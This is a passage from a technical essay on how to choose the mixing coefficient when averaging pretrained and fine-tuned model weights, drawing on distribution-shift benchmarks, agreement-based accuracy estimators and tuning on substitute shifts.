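Here β is the function that predicts shifted accuracy from reference accuracy, fitted to models trained only on the reference distribution. Wortsman and colleagues note that zero-shot CLIP was the first method to show substantial effective robustness consistently across the ImageNet shifts. Fine-tuning raises CLIP's ImageNet accuracy but brings its shifted accuracy closer to what β predicts.

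The ImageNetV2 line gives an estimate of this for the ViT-B/16 path. The figures are approximate because Baek and colleagues fitted the line to a different set of 50 ImageNet models.

| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 predicted by the line | ImageNetV2 measured | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.20 | 76.4 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.40 | 80.5 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 2.8 |
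| 0.70 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 73.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.00 | 81.3 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 0.6 |

Effective robustness falls along the whole path, even while ImageNetV2 accuracy is still rising. Maximising effective robustness would mean leaving the pretrained model unchanged and giving up 11.3 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2.

A model's effective robustness can increase even when the model gets worse. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a CIFAR-10 model's answers with random guesses lifts it above the line. Suppose a model on the CIFAR-10.2 line has 95% reference accuracy and, by Baek and colleagues' fit, 83.6% shifted accuracy. Replacing a random half of its answers with random guesses among the ten classes lowers these to 52.5% and 46.8%. The line predicts only 40.6% shifted accuracy at 52.5% reference accuracy, so the guessing adds 6.2 points of effective robustness. The measure is useful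 for comparing models with similar reference accuracy, but it is a poor objective for choosing α.

### The argument for trusting the reference maximum

A selection rule based on the line would rest on this argument:

1. Across models, shifted accuracy rises with reference accuracy.
2. The models on the interpolation path follow the same relation.
3. The α with the highest reference accuracy therefore has the highest shifted accuracy.

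The conclusion follows from the premises because an increasing function is largest when its input is largest. Miller and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about choosing between models, but only when the relation holds. They also limit their main conjecture to models trained only on the reference distribution.

The argument still holds approximately if models fall slightly off the line. Suppose an increasing function of reference accuracy predicts the shifted accuracy of every model on the path to within ε points. The model with the highest reference accuracy then also has the highest predicted shifted accuracy. Its actual shifted accuracy is at most ε below its prediction, and any other model's is at most ε above its own, so the regret from choosing it is at most 2ε. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ε is 1 point for shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, which would limit the regret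 to 2 points.

For the ViT-B/16 path, the smallest possible ε depends on the shift. The fine-tuned model scores 81.3% on ImageNet and the model at α = 0.40 scores 80.5%, so any increasing function must predict that the fine-tuned model is at least as accurate under shift. But its mean accuracy over the five shifts is 9.7 points lower, so any such function misses at least one of the two models by at least 4.85 points. The same calculation over the whole path gives an ε of only 0.75 on ImageNetV2, where the models nearly follow the relation, but about 9 on ImageNet-A, where they are far from it.

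### Three stretches of the path

In the ViT-B/16 sweep, reference and shifted accuracy rise together, then move in opposite directions, then fall together:

| Stretch of the path | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 0.40 | 68.3 → 80.5 | 58.1 → 63.5 |
| α from 0.40 to 0.70 | 80.5 → 82.6 | 63.5 → 60.6 |
| α from 0.70 to 1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 60.6 → 53.8 |

The path of the larger ViT-L/14 model has the same three stretches.

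Over the 21 models on the ViT-B/16 path, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and mean shifted accuracy is about −0.03, so one is almost no help in predicting the other. For individual test sets, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy is 0.99 for ImageNetV2 and −0.39 for ImageNet-A. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared separate models that learn from images without labels, and also found that ImageNet accuracy correlated more strongly with ImageNetV2 accuracy (0.99) than with accuracy on renditions, sketches and adversarial images (about 0.6).

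Miller and colleagues' theory helps to explain why a pretrained model can break the pattern. It treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points in a space with d dimensions. The shift scales the distance between the clouds, changes their spread, and moves them in a random new direction. A linear classifier trained only on reference data has no information about that direction. When d is large, the classifier's weight vector is almost certainly nearly at right angles to the new direction, so the movement has almost no effect on the classifier and its accuracy lands near the line. The expected deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. But pretraining data may contain information about the new direction, which a pretrained model can use to lie above the line.

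A small example, built on the same kind of model, shows what this does to interpolation. A linear classifier has four features. In the reference data, only feature 1 depends on the class, with an average of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The remaining features average zero, and all four have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Under the shift, feature 2 becomes as informative as feature 1 and the noise doubles. The classifier's accuracy is

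Φ(S / (s·N))

where S is the sum of its weights on the informative features, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and N is the length of the weight vector. The pretrained weights are (1, 1, 1, 0), since pretraining taught the classifier that feature 2 can matter. The fine-tuned weights are (2, 0, 0, 1), because feature 2 was useless in the fine-tuning data. At α = 0.25 the averaged weights are (1.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25).

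| α | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| 0.25 | 77.5 | **72.7** |
| 0.80 | **81.7** | 69.2 |
| 1.00 | 81.4 | 67.3 |

Reference accuracy peaks at exactly α = 0.80 and shifted accuracy at exactly 0.25, so the example has the same three stretches as the real sweep. Every classifier that ignores feature 2 lies on a line with a slope of one half in probit units. The fine-tuned classifier is on that line, and the pretrained one is 10.4 points above it. The interpolation path runs between these two classifiers, so we cannot tell from reference accuracy alone how much of the pretrained model's advantage remains at a given α.

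The quadratic model of the path gives an estimate of how far apart the two peaks will be. Let G_ref and G_D be the points of accuracy that fine-tuning adds on the reference distribution and on a target D. If both curves have the same curvature κ, subtracting one endpoint formula from the other gives

α_ref − α_D = (G_ref − G_D) / κ

Accuracy on the reference and target data peaks at the same mixing coefficient only if fine-tuning helps equally on both. For ViT-B/16, fine-tuning added 13.0 points on ImageNet and removed 13.1 on ImageNet-A. With κ = 60, the formula puts the peaks 0.44 apart, close to the actual distance of roughly 0.4. When fine-tuning brings a model down towards the line, the gain on the target is smaller than the line predicts from the reference gain, and the target's peak moves towards the pretrained end.

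### The learning-rate evidence

The relation can also fail between models fine-tuned separately from the same starting point. For example, the two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart gave shifted accuracies up to 8 points apart. Wortsman and colleagues also found that moving from a small learning rate, 10⁻⁷, to a moderate one, 3·10⁻⁵, raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered shifted accuracy by 8. Tuning the learning rate on ImageNet over that range would therefore have reduced accuracy under shift.

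This seems to contradict Miller and colleagues, who found that changing training settings on CIFAR-10 left models on the line, with an R² of 0.99. The results probably differ because their CIFAR-10 networks had learned everything from the reference data, so no setting could preserve or destroy knowledge from elsewhere. With CLIP, the learning rate partly determines how much of the pretrained model survives, much as α does. Miller and colleagues found a hint of the same effect on iWildCam, where models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different trend from models trained from scratch. The trend also appeared to depend on the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, during fine-tuning.

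Pretraining doesn't always have this effect. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, networks that Miller and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. They suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with new camera traps but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. A practitioner who knows that the fine-tuned model is on the line still needs to know where the pretrained model lies, because the interpolation path runs between the two.

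Wortsman and colleagues found that interpolation makes the learning rate less critical. Interpolating with the model tuned at a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵ produced models as good as or better than those from other training settings. This replaces a search over many settings with a search over α, but choosing α still requires a rule.

### What the trend can still rule out

Reference data are still useful for excluding values of α when another value would give higher accuracy on both the reference and shifted data. In all four CLIP sweeps, mean shifted accuracy falls as α increases past the value with the highest ImageNet accuracy. Larger values are worse on both measures, so a practitioner can discard them without knowing which of the five shifts will occur. For the end-to-end ViT-B/16 model, this removes every α above 0.75, including the fine-tuned model itself.

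Like the tolerance rule, the exclusion assumes that the target's best α is no higher than the reference peak. This follows from the formula for the distance between peaks when fine-tuning helps on the reference data at least as much as on the target. That is normally the case because fine-tuning uses reference data.

The reference data give an upper limit for α but no lower limit. For ViT-B/16, both accuracies are lower at values of α below 0.40 than at 0.40, but ImageNet accuracy keeps rising smoothly past that point, so it can't be used to locate the peak in shifted accuracy. The tolerance rule or a fixed default is therefore needed to choose how far below the upper limit to set α.

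The linear trend between reference and shifted accuracy is more informative when the target resembles a newly collected version of the reference dataset, as ImageNetV2 does. Miller and colleagues suggest that after observing a linear trend on one shift, it is reasonable to expect one on similar shifts. Using this to choose α would require observing the trend among models on the interpolation path, because a trend among separately trained models is little evidence of how those models behave.

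### Agreement on the line

Baek and colleagues found a way to check for the line without target labels. Their method uses agreement, the fraction of inputs on which two models give the same answer.

Baek and colleagues computed agreement for pairs of neural networks on reference data and on shifted data, and applied the probit transform to both accuracy and agreement. When shifted accuracy plotted against reference accuracy fell on a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. On ImageNetV2, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. When accuracy did not fall on a line, as on Camelyon, agreement didn't either. The match in slope and intercept did not extend to other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, and Baek and colleagues leave explaining why it holds for neural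 networks to future work.

Their simpler estimator, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled reference data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on reference inputs and on unlabelled target inputs.
3. Fit a line that predicts target agreement from reference agreement, in probit units.
4. Put each model's reference accuracy into that line to estimate its target accuracy.

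For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line gives an estimate of 70.7% on ImageNetV2, 2 points above the 68.7% from the accuracy line.

ALine-S cannot improve the choice of α over selecting by reference accuracy. As long as the fitted slope is positive, its estimate rises with reference accuracy, so both methods rank the models on the path in the same order. ALine-S may estimate the chosen model's shifted accuracy well even when another model on the path is more accurate under the shift.

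The more elaborate version, ALine-D, can rank the models differently, because it also uses each model's own agreement with the others on target inputs. Let r(h) be the probit of model h's reference accuracy, which is known, and z(h) the probit of its target accuracy, which is not. Every pair of models h and h′ gives one equation:

½·[z(h) + z(h′)] = Φ⁻¹(Agr_target) + a·(½·[r(h) + r(h′)] − Φ⁻¹(Agr_ref))

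Agr_target and Agr_ref are the pair's agreement on target and reference inputs, and a is the slope of the agreement line. Three models give enough equations to solve for all the unknown accuracies, and with more than three the method finds the best overall fit. A grid of 21 values of α would give 210 equations, one for each pair of models.

The average error in estimated accuracy was small on most shifts with a clear line. For ALine-D it was 1.3 points on the satellite images, 2.1 on ImageNetV2 and 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2. A method from Garg and colleagues based on the model's confidence had a lower error on ImageNetV2, at 1.1 points. On the two shifts without a clear line, ALine-D's error was about 5 points. Even a 2-point error is large for choosing α, since mean shifted accuracy on the ViT-B/16 path varies by only 2 points between α = 0.15 and α = 0.65. But an error shared by all the models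 would not change their order, so these averages do not establish how well ALine-D would choose α.

Baek and colleagues also applied ALine-D to checkpoints from a single training run, which are closer to an interpolation path than separately trained networks. The average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. Checkpoints of a network trained from scratch still differ from averages with a pretrained model, because none of them starts above the line. Whether α should be lower or higher also depends on which model is right when the pretrained and fine-tuned models disagree about an image, and agreement can't be used to determine this because it treats both models alike.

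Agreement methods need unlabelled target inputs, so they belong to the intermediate state of information. They are most useful as a warning, because agreements that do not fall on a line are direct evidence against trusting reference accuracy on that target. If the agreements do fall on a line, the models whose agreement was measured probably follow a common trend, provided that the pairs include models from the whole path and not just several versions of the fine-tuned model.

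Accuracy estimators have particular trouble when models rely on shortcuts. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares these estimators under shift, found that they failed on datasets whose subgroups came from a strong but misleading association between a class and another attribute. For comparison, it also tested them on subgroups without such an association, the seven object classes of the image dataset PACS. They did not fail there, and an agreement-based method had rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

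### Do benchmarks with a line represent real targets?

A shortcut of this kind is called a spurious correlation. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, gives the example of cows photographed on pasture and camels on sand. A model may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow, which raises reference accuracy but lowers accuracy on cows photographed anywhere else. With enough such shortcuts, the trend between the two accuracies could be negative.

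Such downward trends may be rare because the benchmarks seldom test for them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed the line. They conclude that these datasets are probably unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the misleading association. If they are right, a strong line on a benchmark partly reflects which shifts its creators included, and gives little assurance about a target where relying on a spurious feature stops working.

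The trend can also reverse for some groups of examples within a test set that follows the line overall. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for such groups with a gradient-based method, OODSelect. They found coherent groups, some making up more than half of the test set, in which models with higher reference accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. Because OODSelect looks for reversals, these results show that reversals exist, but not that a new target will consist of such examples. The danger when choosing α is that one of these groups may be much more common in deployment than it was in the benchmark.

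Selecting a training method by reference accuracy can pick the worse one when a shortcut reverses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training of text classifiers with invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training environments. The experiments combined three kinds of shortcut with three datasets. Ordinary training had higher reference accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but lower accuracy in all nine when the shortcut was inverted, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The shortcuts were deliberately constructed, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about ordinary deployments.

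On an interpolation path, such a reversal could favour either endpoint. If fine-tuning taught the model the shortcut, a lower α would remove some of it. If the shortcut came from pretraining and the fine-tuning data helped correct it, a lower α would bring it back. Reference accuracy could be the same in both cases, so a practitioner who suspects a particular shortcut needs examples where that shortcut fails.

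## Tuning on substitute shifts, and what happens on unforeseen ones

Reference data can give an upper limit for α, but not how far below that limit to go. Labelled data from some other shift can help with this. Someone who has fine-tuned on ImageNet may not know what images will arrive in deployment, but can still download ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R and see which α does best on them. This works if the target favours roughly the same α as the substitutes do. A practitioner with several substitutes can partly test that assumption by treating each of them in turn as the unknown target:

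1. Fine-tune once, and build the averaged model at each α on a grid.
2. Measure the accuracy of every model on every substitute shift.
3. Set one shift aside and choose the α with the highest mean accuracy on the others.
4. Compute the regret of that α on the shift set aside.
5. Repeat for each shift, then choose the final α using all of them.

The regrets in step 4 estimate how far the final choice will fall short of the best α on a new shift. With five shifts and 11 values of α, the check takes 55 evaluations and no further training.

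### Model selection in domain generalization

The check adapts leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, a method from research on domain generalization, where a domain is one source or style of data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the DomainBed testbed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and compared this method with two others. One holds back part of every training domain and picks the model that does best on the held-back data, much like choosing α on reference data. The other, called the oracle, picks the model using data from the test domain.

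When tuning leaves out a training domain, each round trains on fewer domains than the final model will have, so the best setting for the smaller training set may not be the best for the full one. Choosing α on separate datasets avoids this problem because those datasets are used only for evaluation, so the fine-tuned model is the same in every round.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that validation accuracy on the available domains is a biased guide to accuracy elsewhere, because it tends to favour models that overfit those domains. They add a second measure, the variation of a feature, where a feature is a number that the model computes from each input. A feature's variation is the largest difference between its distributions for the same class in two domains, taken over all classes and all pairs of domains.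 For example, if a feature that responds to grass is active on 90% of cow photographs in one domain and 30% in another, its distributions for cows differ by 0.6 in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

Ye and colleagues assume that a feature which helps to tell the classes apart and varies little across the available domains also varies little across unseen ones. Under that assumption, they prove a bound on how much the model's worst-domain loss can increase when unseen domains are included, and the bound shrinks to zero as the variation across available domains does. They therefore select models that combine high validation accuracy with low variation. In their experiments, these models were more accurate on unseen domains than those selected by the baseline criteria. They designed the criterion for domain generalization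 in general, so how well it would pick a point on an interpolation path is an open question.

They also describe a case in which no criterion can work. In every available domain, images of class 0 have a red background and images of class 1 have a blue one, but in the unseen domains the colours are swapped. The colour feature does not vary across the available domains. A leave-one-out check would be equally reassuring, because each domain left out has the same misleading colours as the rest.

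### The check on the ViT-B/16 sweep

Wortsman and colleagues' sweep has all the data for this check. The table shows the results for the end-to-end ViT-B/16 model, with α in steps of 0.1, and the regret of the fixed default for comparison.

| Shift left out | α chosen on the other four | Regret | Regret of α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.30 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Sketch | 0.40 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
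| ObjectNet | 0.40 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.40 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Mean | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Regret is at most 0.8 points in four of the five rounds. It is higher when ImageNetV2 is held out, because that is the only shift that peaks above α = 0.40 and the remaining data give no reason to choose a higher value. Tuning on four labelled shifts does slightly better than α = 0.5 on average and slightly worse in the worst case, which is a small benefit for the effort of collecting them.

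The more cautious criterion of minimising the largest regret among the four available shifts, instead of maximising their mean accuracy, leads to the same five choices. Counting ImageNet's own validation data as a further dataset, since ImageNetV2 resembles it, raises the chosen coefficient to 0.40 when ImageNetV2 is the missing shift and cuts the regret there to 1.1. But it also raises the choice to 0.50 when ImageNet-A is missing, where the regret becomes 2.4, and the mean regret stays at 0.8.

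Many practitioners will have only one substitute shift. The next table gives the regret from tuning on one shift and deploying on another, using all 21 values of α in the sweep. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R share a row because α = 0.25 is one of the values at which both reach their highest accuracy.

| Tuned on | α | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
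| ImageNetV2 | 0.70 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Sketch or ObjectNet | 0.40 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R | 0.25 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The mean regret over all 20 pairs of different shifts is 1.5 points, worse than the default. Most of this comes from using ImageNetV2 as the substitute. It is a poor substitute because it is so close to the reference data that tuning on it gives nearly the same α as tuning on ImageNet. With any of the other four shifts as the substitute, the mean regret is 0.9 points.

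Tuning α on ImageNetV2 and testing on ImageNet-A loses 7.2 points, while the reverse loses 3.3, because accuracy on ImageNet-A changes more sharply with α. If only one substitute shift is available, a hard one on which fine-tuning reduced accuracy is the safer choice, at least among these five.

### How many substitutes are enough?

The quadratic model gives a rough answer. Suppose the best coefficients for different shifts vary around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and that all the curves have the same curvature κ. Tuning on n shifts then chooses the average of their best values. If the target is another independent draw from the same population, the expected regret is

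½·κ·σ²·(1 + 1/n)

The 1 comes from the target's own distance from μ, and the 1/n from the error in estimating μ with n shifts. A fixed value α₀ has an expected regret of

½·κ·[σ² + (α₀ − μ)²]

Comparing the two, tuning does better on average only if α₀ is more than σ/√n away from μ.

For ViT-B/16, the five best values in the table have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. With four substitutes, σ/√n is 0.09, and the default of one half is 0.10 from the mean, so the formula predicts nearly equal regret for the two. With κ = 60, the expected regret is 2.0 points for one substitute and 1.3 for either four substitutes or the default. The actual regret was 1.5 points for one substitute, 0.8 for four and 1.0 for the default. The formula overestimates regret partly because ImageNetV2, the shift farthest from the others, has an unusually flat curve.

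Collecting more substitutes has quickly diminishing returns. Going from one to four lowers the predicted regret by 0.8 points, but going from four to infinitely many lowers it by only 0.3 more. The remaining 1.0 point comes from differences between shifts, and no amount of substitute data removes it.

Tuning on substitute shifts helps more when the model's best α is far from the default of 0.5. For BASIC-L, the best compromise over the five shifts was α = 0.15, which is 0.35 below the default. If σ is about the same as for ViT-B/16, tuning on even one typical substitute should do better than using the default. Practitioners can't know beforehand how far their model's best α is from 0.5, so the check is reasonable when they already have suitable datasets.

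The estimate also depends on the target coming from the same population as the substitutes. If the mean of the target's population differs by δ, the expected regret rises by ½·κ·δ². One such target is the video dataset YTBB-Robust, where the best α is about 0.07. A practitioner who chose 0.40 because it was best on all the other shifts would lose about 3.7 points there, even though a leave-one-out check on those shifts could have given excellent results.

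### Object detectors and the objects nobody listed

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. In *Losing the name before the box* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), the target is the set of objects missing from the fine-tuning data's class list. Such objects matter in obstacle detection, for example, where a robot should notice an obstacle even if nobody thought to list it. The in-domain test set, which serves as the reference data here, contains no labelled examples of these objects.

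The researchers count how many of these objects the detector still draws a box around, whatever label it gives them. Overlap between a proposed box and the true one is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Coverage is then

C = (objects that at least one of the detector's top 300 boxes overlaps by τ or more) / (all objects outside the list)

with τ set to 0.5 or 0.7. As a substitute for unlisted objects, they use 21,861 labelled objects in COCO, a public set of everyday photographs, whose classes none of the fine-tuning lists include.

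The models were fine-tuned on small datasets of 185 training images, one of tabletop objects and another of car parts and damage. Fine-tuning lowered coverage in all four main architectures while accuracy on the listed classes improved. On the tabletop data, OWLv2's coverage fell the most, from 90.1% to 37.8% at τ = 0.7. Its mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 100 for placing and labelling boxes correctly, rose from 63.8 to 79.8 on the listed classes.

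In-domain accuracy was again a poor guide to coverage. Two versions of the detector YOLOX with the same in-domain mAP, 18.16, had coverage of 61.1% and 72.5%. Bui and colleagues also compared YOLOX models that differed in random seed and in how many layers fine-tuning could change. The model with the higher mAP had the higher coverage in only 12% to 21% of pairs, so choosing by mAP was much worse than choosing at random.

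They remedy this by averaging the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. Their coefficient multiplies the pretrained weights, so the 0.25 they recommend is α = 0.75 in the convention used here. They tested this on six combinations of three architectures and two fine-tuning datasets, and coverage rose in all six. In-domain mAP fell by less than one point in four of them and by at most 2.47 points in the other two.

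Bui and colleagues had chosen α = 0.75 from these same six curves, so they then tested how well the choice transfers. They left out one combination at a time and used the other five to find the α with the largest mean gain in coverage, subject to a mean loss of at most one point of mAP. All six rounds gave an α between 0.73 and 0.75. Coverage improved on the left-out combination every time, and each gain was within 0.25 points of the gain from the best α in hindsight under the same limit.

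The choice depends heavily on that limit. With a limit of a quarter of a point, the mean chosen α was 0.85, and with five points it was 0.64. At four of the five limits Bui and colleagues tried, the α values from the six rounds were within 0.05 of each other. They conclude that the selection rule, but not the value 0.75, transfers between detectors, and they advise practitioners to set their own limit instead of copying that value. The procedure is close to the tolerance rule, but it uses other models' curves to predict the loss in reference accuracy at each α.

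A default of α = 0.5 would have been a bad choice for some of these detectors. On the tabletop data, YOLOX scored 80.0 mAP at α = 0.75, 66.6 at 0.5 and 24.2 at 0.25. CLIP models lose far less on ImageNet between α = 0.75 and 0.5. A practitioner who used the CLIP default for detectors would at least see the drop in the in-domain scores.

Some networks also store numbers that training doesn't adjust by gradient descent, such as the running averages of input mean and variance in batch normalization layers. Bui and colleagues average these statistics along with the weights. In YOLOX, averaging the statistics accounted for about a third of the recovered coverage on the car data and over half on the tabletop data. Recomputing them on the fine-tuning images instead, a common practice after averaging weights, left in-domain accuracy about the same but lowered coverage by 2 to 3.5 points. The same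 α can therefore produce noticeably different models, depending on how these statistics are set.

At equal in-domain accuracy, penalising distance from the pretrained weights during training gave better results than weight averaging in 22 of 24 comparisons on the detector Faster R-CNN, but worse in all 24 on YOLOX.

The agreement between the six rounds is impressive, but every round measures coverage on the same target, COCO objects, while changing the detector or the fine-tuning data. The ViT-B/16 check instead keeps the model and changes the target. The detector result is therefore good evidence that an α tuned on some models can work for another model facing the same shift, but little evidence that it would work for objects unlike those in COCO.

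Mixing may even have a different effect on such objects. The pretrained detectors had already learned the COCO classes, so fine-tuning could make them forget those classes. Bui and colleagues also tested three architectures on LVIS, a dataset with many more classes. After fine-tuning, coverage at τ = 0.5 fell by 2.8 to 9.3 points on the 61 classes that the pretrained models had learned, but rose by 2.5 to 4.5 points on the 691 that they hadn't. For an object that is new to both models, the fine-tuned endpoint may be better, and mixing in pretrained weights could undo some of the gain. This possibility concerns the objects for which a practitioner has no data, but Bui and colleagues did not report a sweep of α on the unlearned classes that would test it.

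### Tasks that stand in for everything else

When the aim is to teach a model something new without harming what it already does well, the possible targets are all its existing abilities, and nobody can test every one. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, use one existing task to represent the rest. Their method, PAINT, fine-tunes CLIP on a task that CLIP does badly, such as reading house numbers, while keeping the text encoder fixed so that the model can still classify images into any set of classes. They then choose the α with the highest average accuracy on two validation sets, one from the new task and one from a "supported" task that the model already does well, usually ImageNet.

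On nine new tasks, this raised the accuracy of a ViT-L/14 model by 15 to 60 points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. But ImageNet helped to choose α, so its own accuracy can't show how well it works as a substitute. To test that, Ilharco and colleagues replaced ImageNet with four other supported tasks: the small-image datasets CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, the food photographs of Food101, and the object photographs of STL10. The best α changed little, and choosing it with a different supported task did not substantially lower average accuracy. In a separate experiment, they trained CLIP on ten small tasks, chose α using ImageNet, and then checked Food101 and STL10. Accuracy on both also fell less than with the alternative methods.

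This stability is less surprising given how the tasks were sorted. A task counted as supported if a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features beat zero-shot accuracy by no more than ten points. The pretrained model is therefore strong on all five supported tasks, so fine-tuning it on house numbers or satellite images can do little to improve its accuracy on them and may reduce it. By the endpoint formula, tasks on which fine-tuning changes accuracy by similar amounts should favour similar values of α, even if their images look very different.

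Ilharco and colleagues found, however, that fine-tuning a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet raised its accuracy on handwritten digits by more than 20 points, though ImageNet has no digit classes. If κ is again about 60, the best α for the digits would be above 0.8. A practitioner who chose α to protect supported tasks would have unknowingly given up some of this gain. Missing an unexpected gain is usually less serious than causing an unexpected loss, so supported tasks are a sensible substitute when the priority is to avoid harm.

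### Substitutes that resemble the test

A language model can generate validation data on request. Hao and colleagues chose α using 600 conversations written by GPT-4. They gave the model the name of one of MT-Bench's eight categories and an example from the benchmark itself, and asked for similar two-turn instructions. They compared nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, by the loss on these conversations.

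This is a reasonable way to tune, but it requires knowing what the test looks like. Someone with a handful of real user requests and no time to label more could use the same method. Without a description of the target, a person could still generate data, but it would cover only the shifts they imagined.

The validation loss and MT-Bench also measure different things. The loss is low when a model assigns high probability to the text of the conversations, while MT-Bench uses GPT-4's grades for the model's own answers. The best α may differ between the two, as it did between accuracy and diversity in Dang and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Hao and colleagues do not report the benchmark score at every α for each model, so the regret from using the generated set is unknown.

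*ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, a clothing-retrieval paper, tunes α on its test benchmarks. It tries ten values on three benchmarks with 2,000 queries each and keeps 0.4, the value that maximizes its smallest lead over two rival models. The paper argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting, and reports that every α from 0.3 to 0.6 beats all the baselines.

As far as sampling error goes, the argument is mostly right. Suppose each query gives a score between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With m values of α and n queries, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that every measured mean is within

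√(ln(2m/0.05) / (2n))

of its true value. For ten values and 2,000 queries, this is 3.9 points, and for a million values it would still be only 6.6. The guarantee is loose, but it shows how little the number of candidates matters.

Suppose, more realistically, that any two of the ten models get different results on 4% of queries. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of about 0.45 points. Even if all ten were equally good, the highest score would overstate the chosen model's quality by only about half a point.

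Half a point is still more than the model's smallest lead, which is on Fashion200k, one of the two benchmarks from outside the company's catalogue. There the model finds 28.6% of the relevant images in its top ten results, compared with 28.3% for the closest rival. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* uses new relevance labels from a language model because many of the public ones were wrong or missing. Under the public labels, the rival leads by 2.7 points. The new labels may well be better, but a choice based on the smallest lead depends far more on the relabelling than on which 2,000 queries the benchmark contains.

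The larger risk is a customer whose catalogue resembles none of the three benchmarks. The bound above covers only sampling error on new queries from those benchmarks. In the ViT-B/16 sweep, tuning on ImageNetV2's 10,000 images would locate the best α for that dataset to within a few tenths of a point of accuracy. Although α is a single scalar, the same value loses 7.2 points on ImageNet-A, and a million more ImageNetV2 images wouldn't help.

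The wide window from 0.3 to 0.6 is only partly reassuring, because fine-tuning changed performance little on both outside benchmarks. It lowered the share of relevant images found by 1.3 points on Fashion200k and raised it by 0.6 on H&M. When the two endpoints are that close, the endpoint formula puts the best α near one half. A catalogue on which fine-tuning had lowered that share by ten points would probably need a much lower α.

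### Can synthetic corruptions replace natural shifts?

The easiest substitute to make is a corrupted copy of the reference data. Validation images can be blurred, made noisy or lowered in contrast, and their labels stay correct. But a corruption that lowers the accuracy of every model on the path by the same number of points doesn't change which α is best.

How well corrupted images work as a substitute depends on whether the corruption removes the fine-tuned model's advantage over the pretrained one. Corrupted ImageNet photographs still show the same objects, from the same sources, as the fine-tuning data, so the fine-tuned model may keep much of its advantage. Suppose fine-tuning improved accuracy on blurred ImageNet by 9 points, as it did on ImageNetV2. The endpoint formula would then put the best α at 0.65, and using that value on ImageNet-A would lose 5.7 points. The 9-point gain on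 blurred images is hypothetical because Wortsman and colleagues' sweep has no corrupted images, but a practitioner can measure the actual gain by testing the two endpoints on them.

Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that corruptions vary considerably in how much they add to reference accuracy. Accuracy on foggy images followed reference accuracy so closely that testing on fog added hardly any information, while the relation was much weaker for random noise. However, they trained most of their networks on CIFAR-10 alone, so this is only indirect evidence about interpolation that starts from a model like CLIP. Even a corruption that separates the endpoints might favour a different α from the one needed for sketches or unusual viewpoints.

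Ten datasets with different kinds of blur and noise may represent only one or two independent shifts, but in a simple average they would outweigh a single set of sketches. The n in the regret formula is the number of independent shifts. It would be better to average within each family of corruptions first, and then across families.

Synthetic data can work well when someone knows in advance how the model will fail. Writing in an image easily misleads CLIP, which can classify a cat as a dog if a note saying "dog" is attached to it. Ilharco and colleagues imitated this by printing wrong class names over photographs of scenes, in varying fonts, sizes and colours. They fine-tuned a ViT-L/14 on these images, applied PAINT, and tested the resulting model on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes attached. None of the objects belonged to a class in the training data. Accuracy rose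 by 41 points, far more than chance could explain even with only 110 images, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

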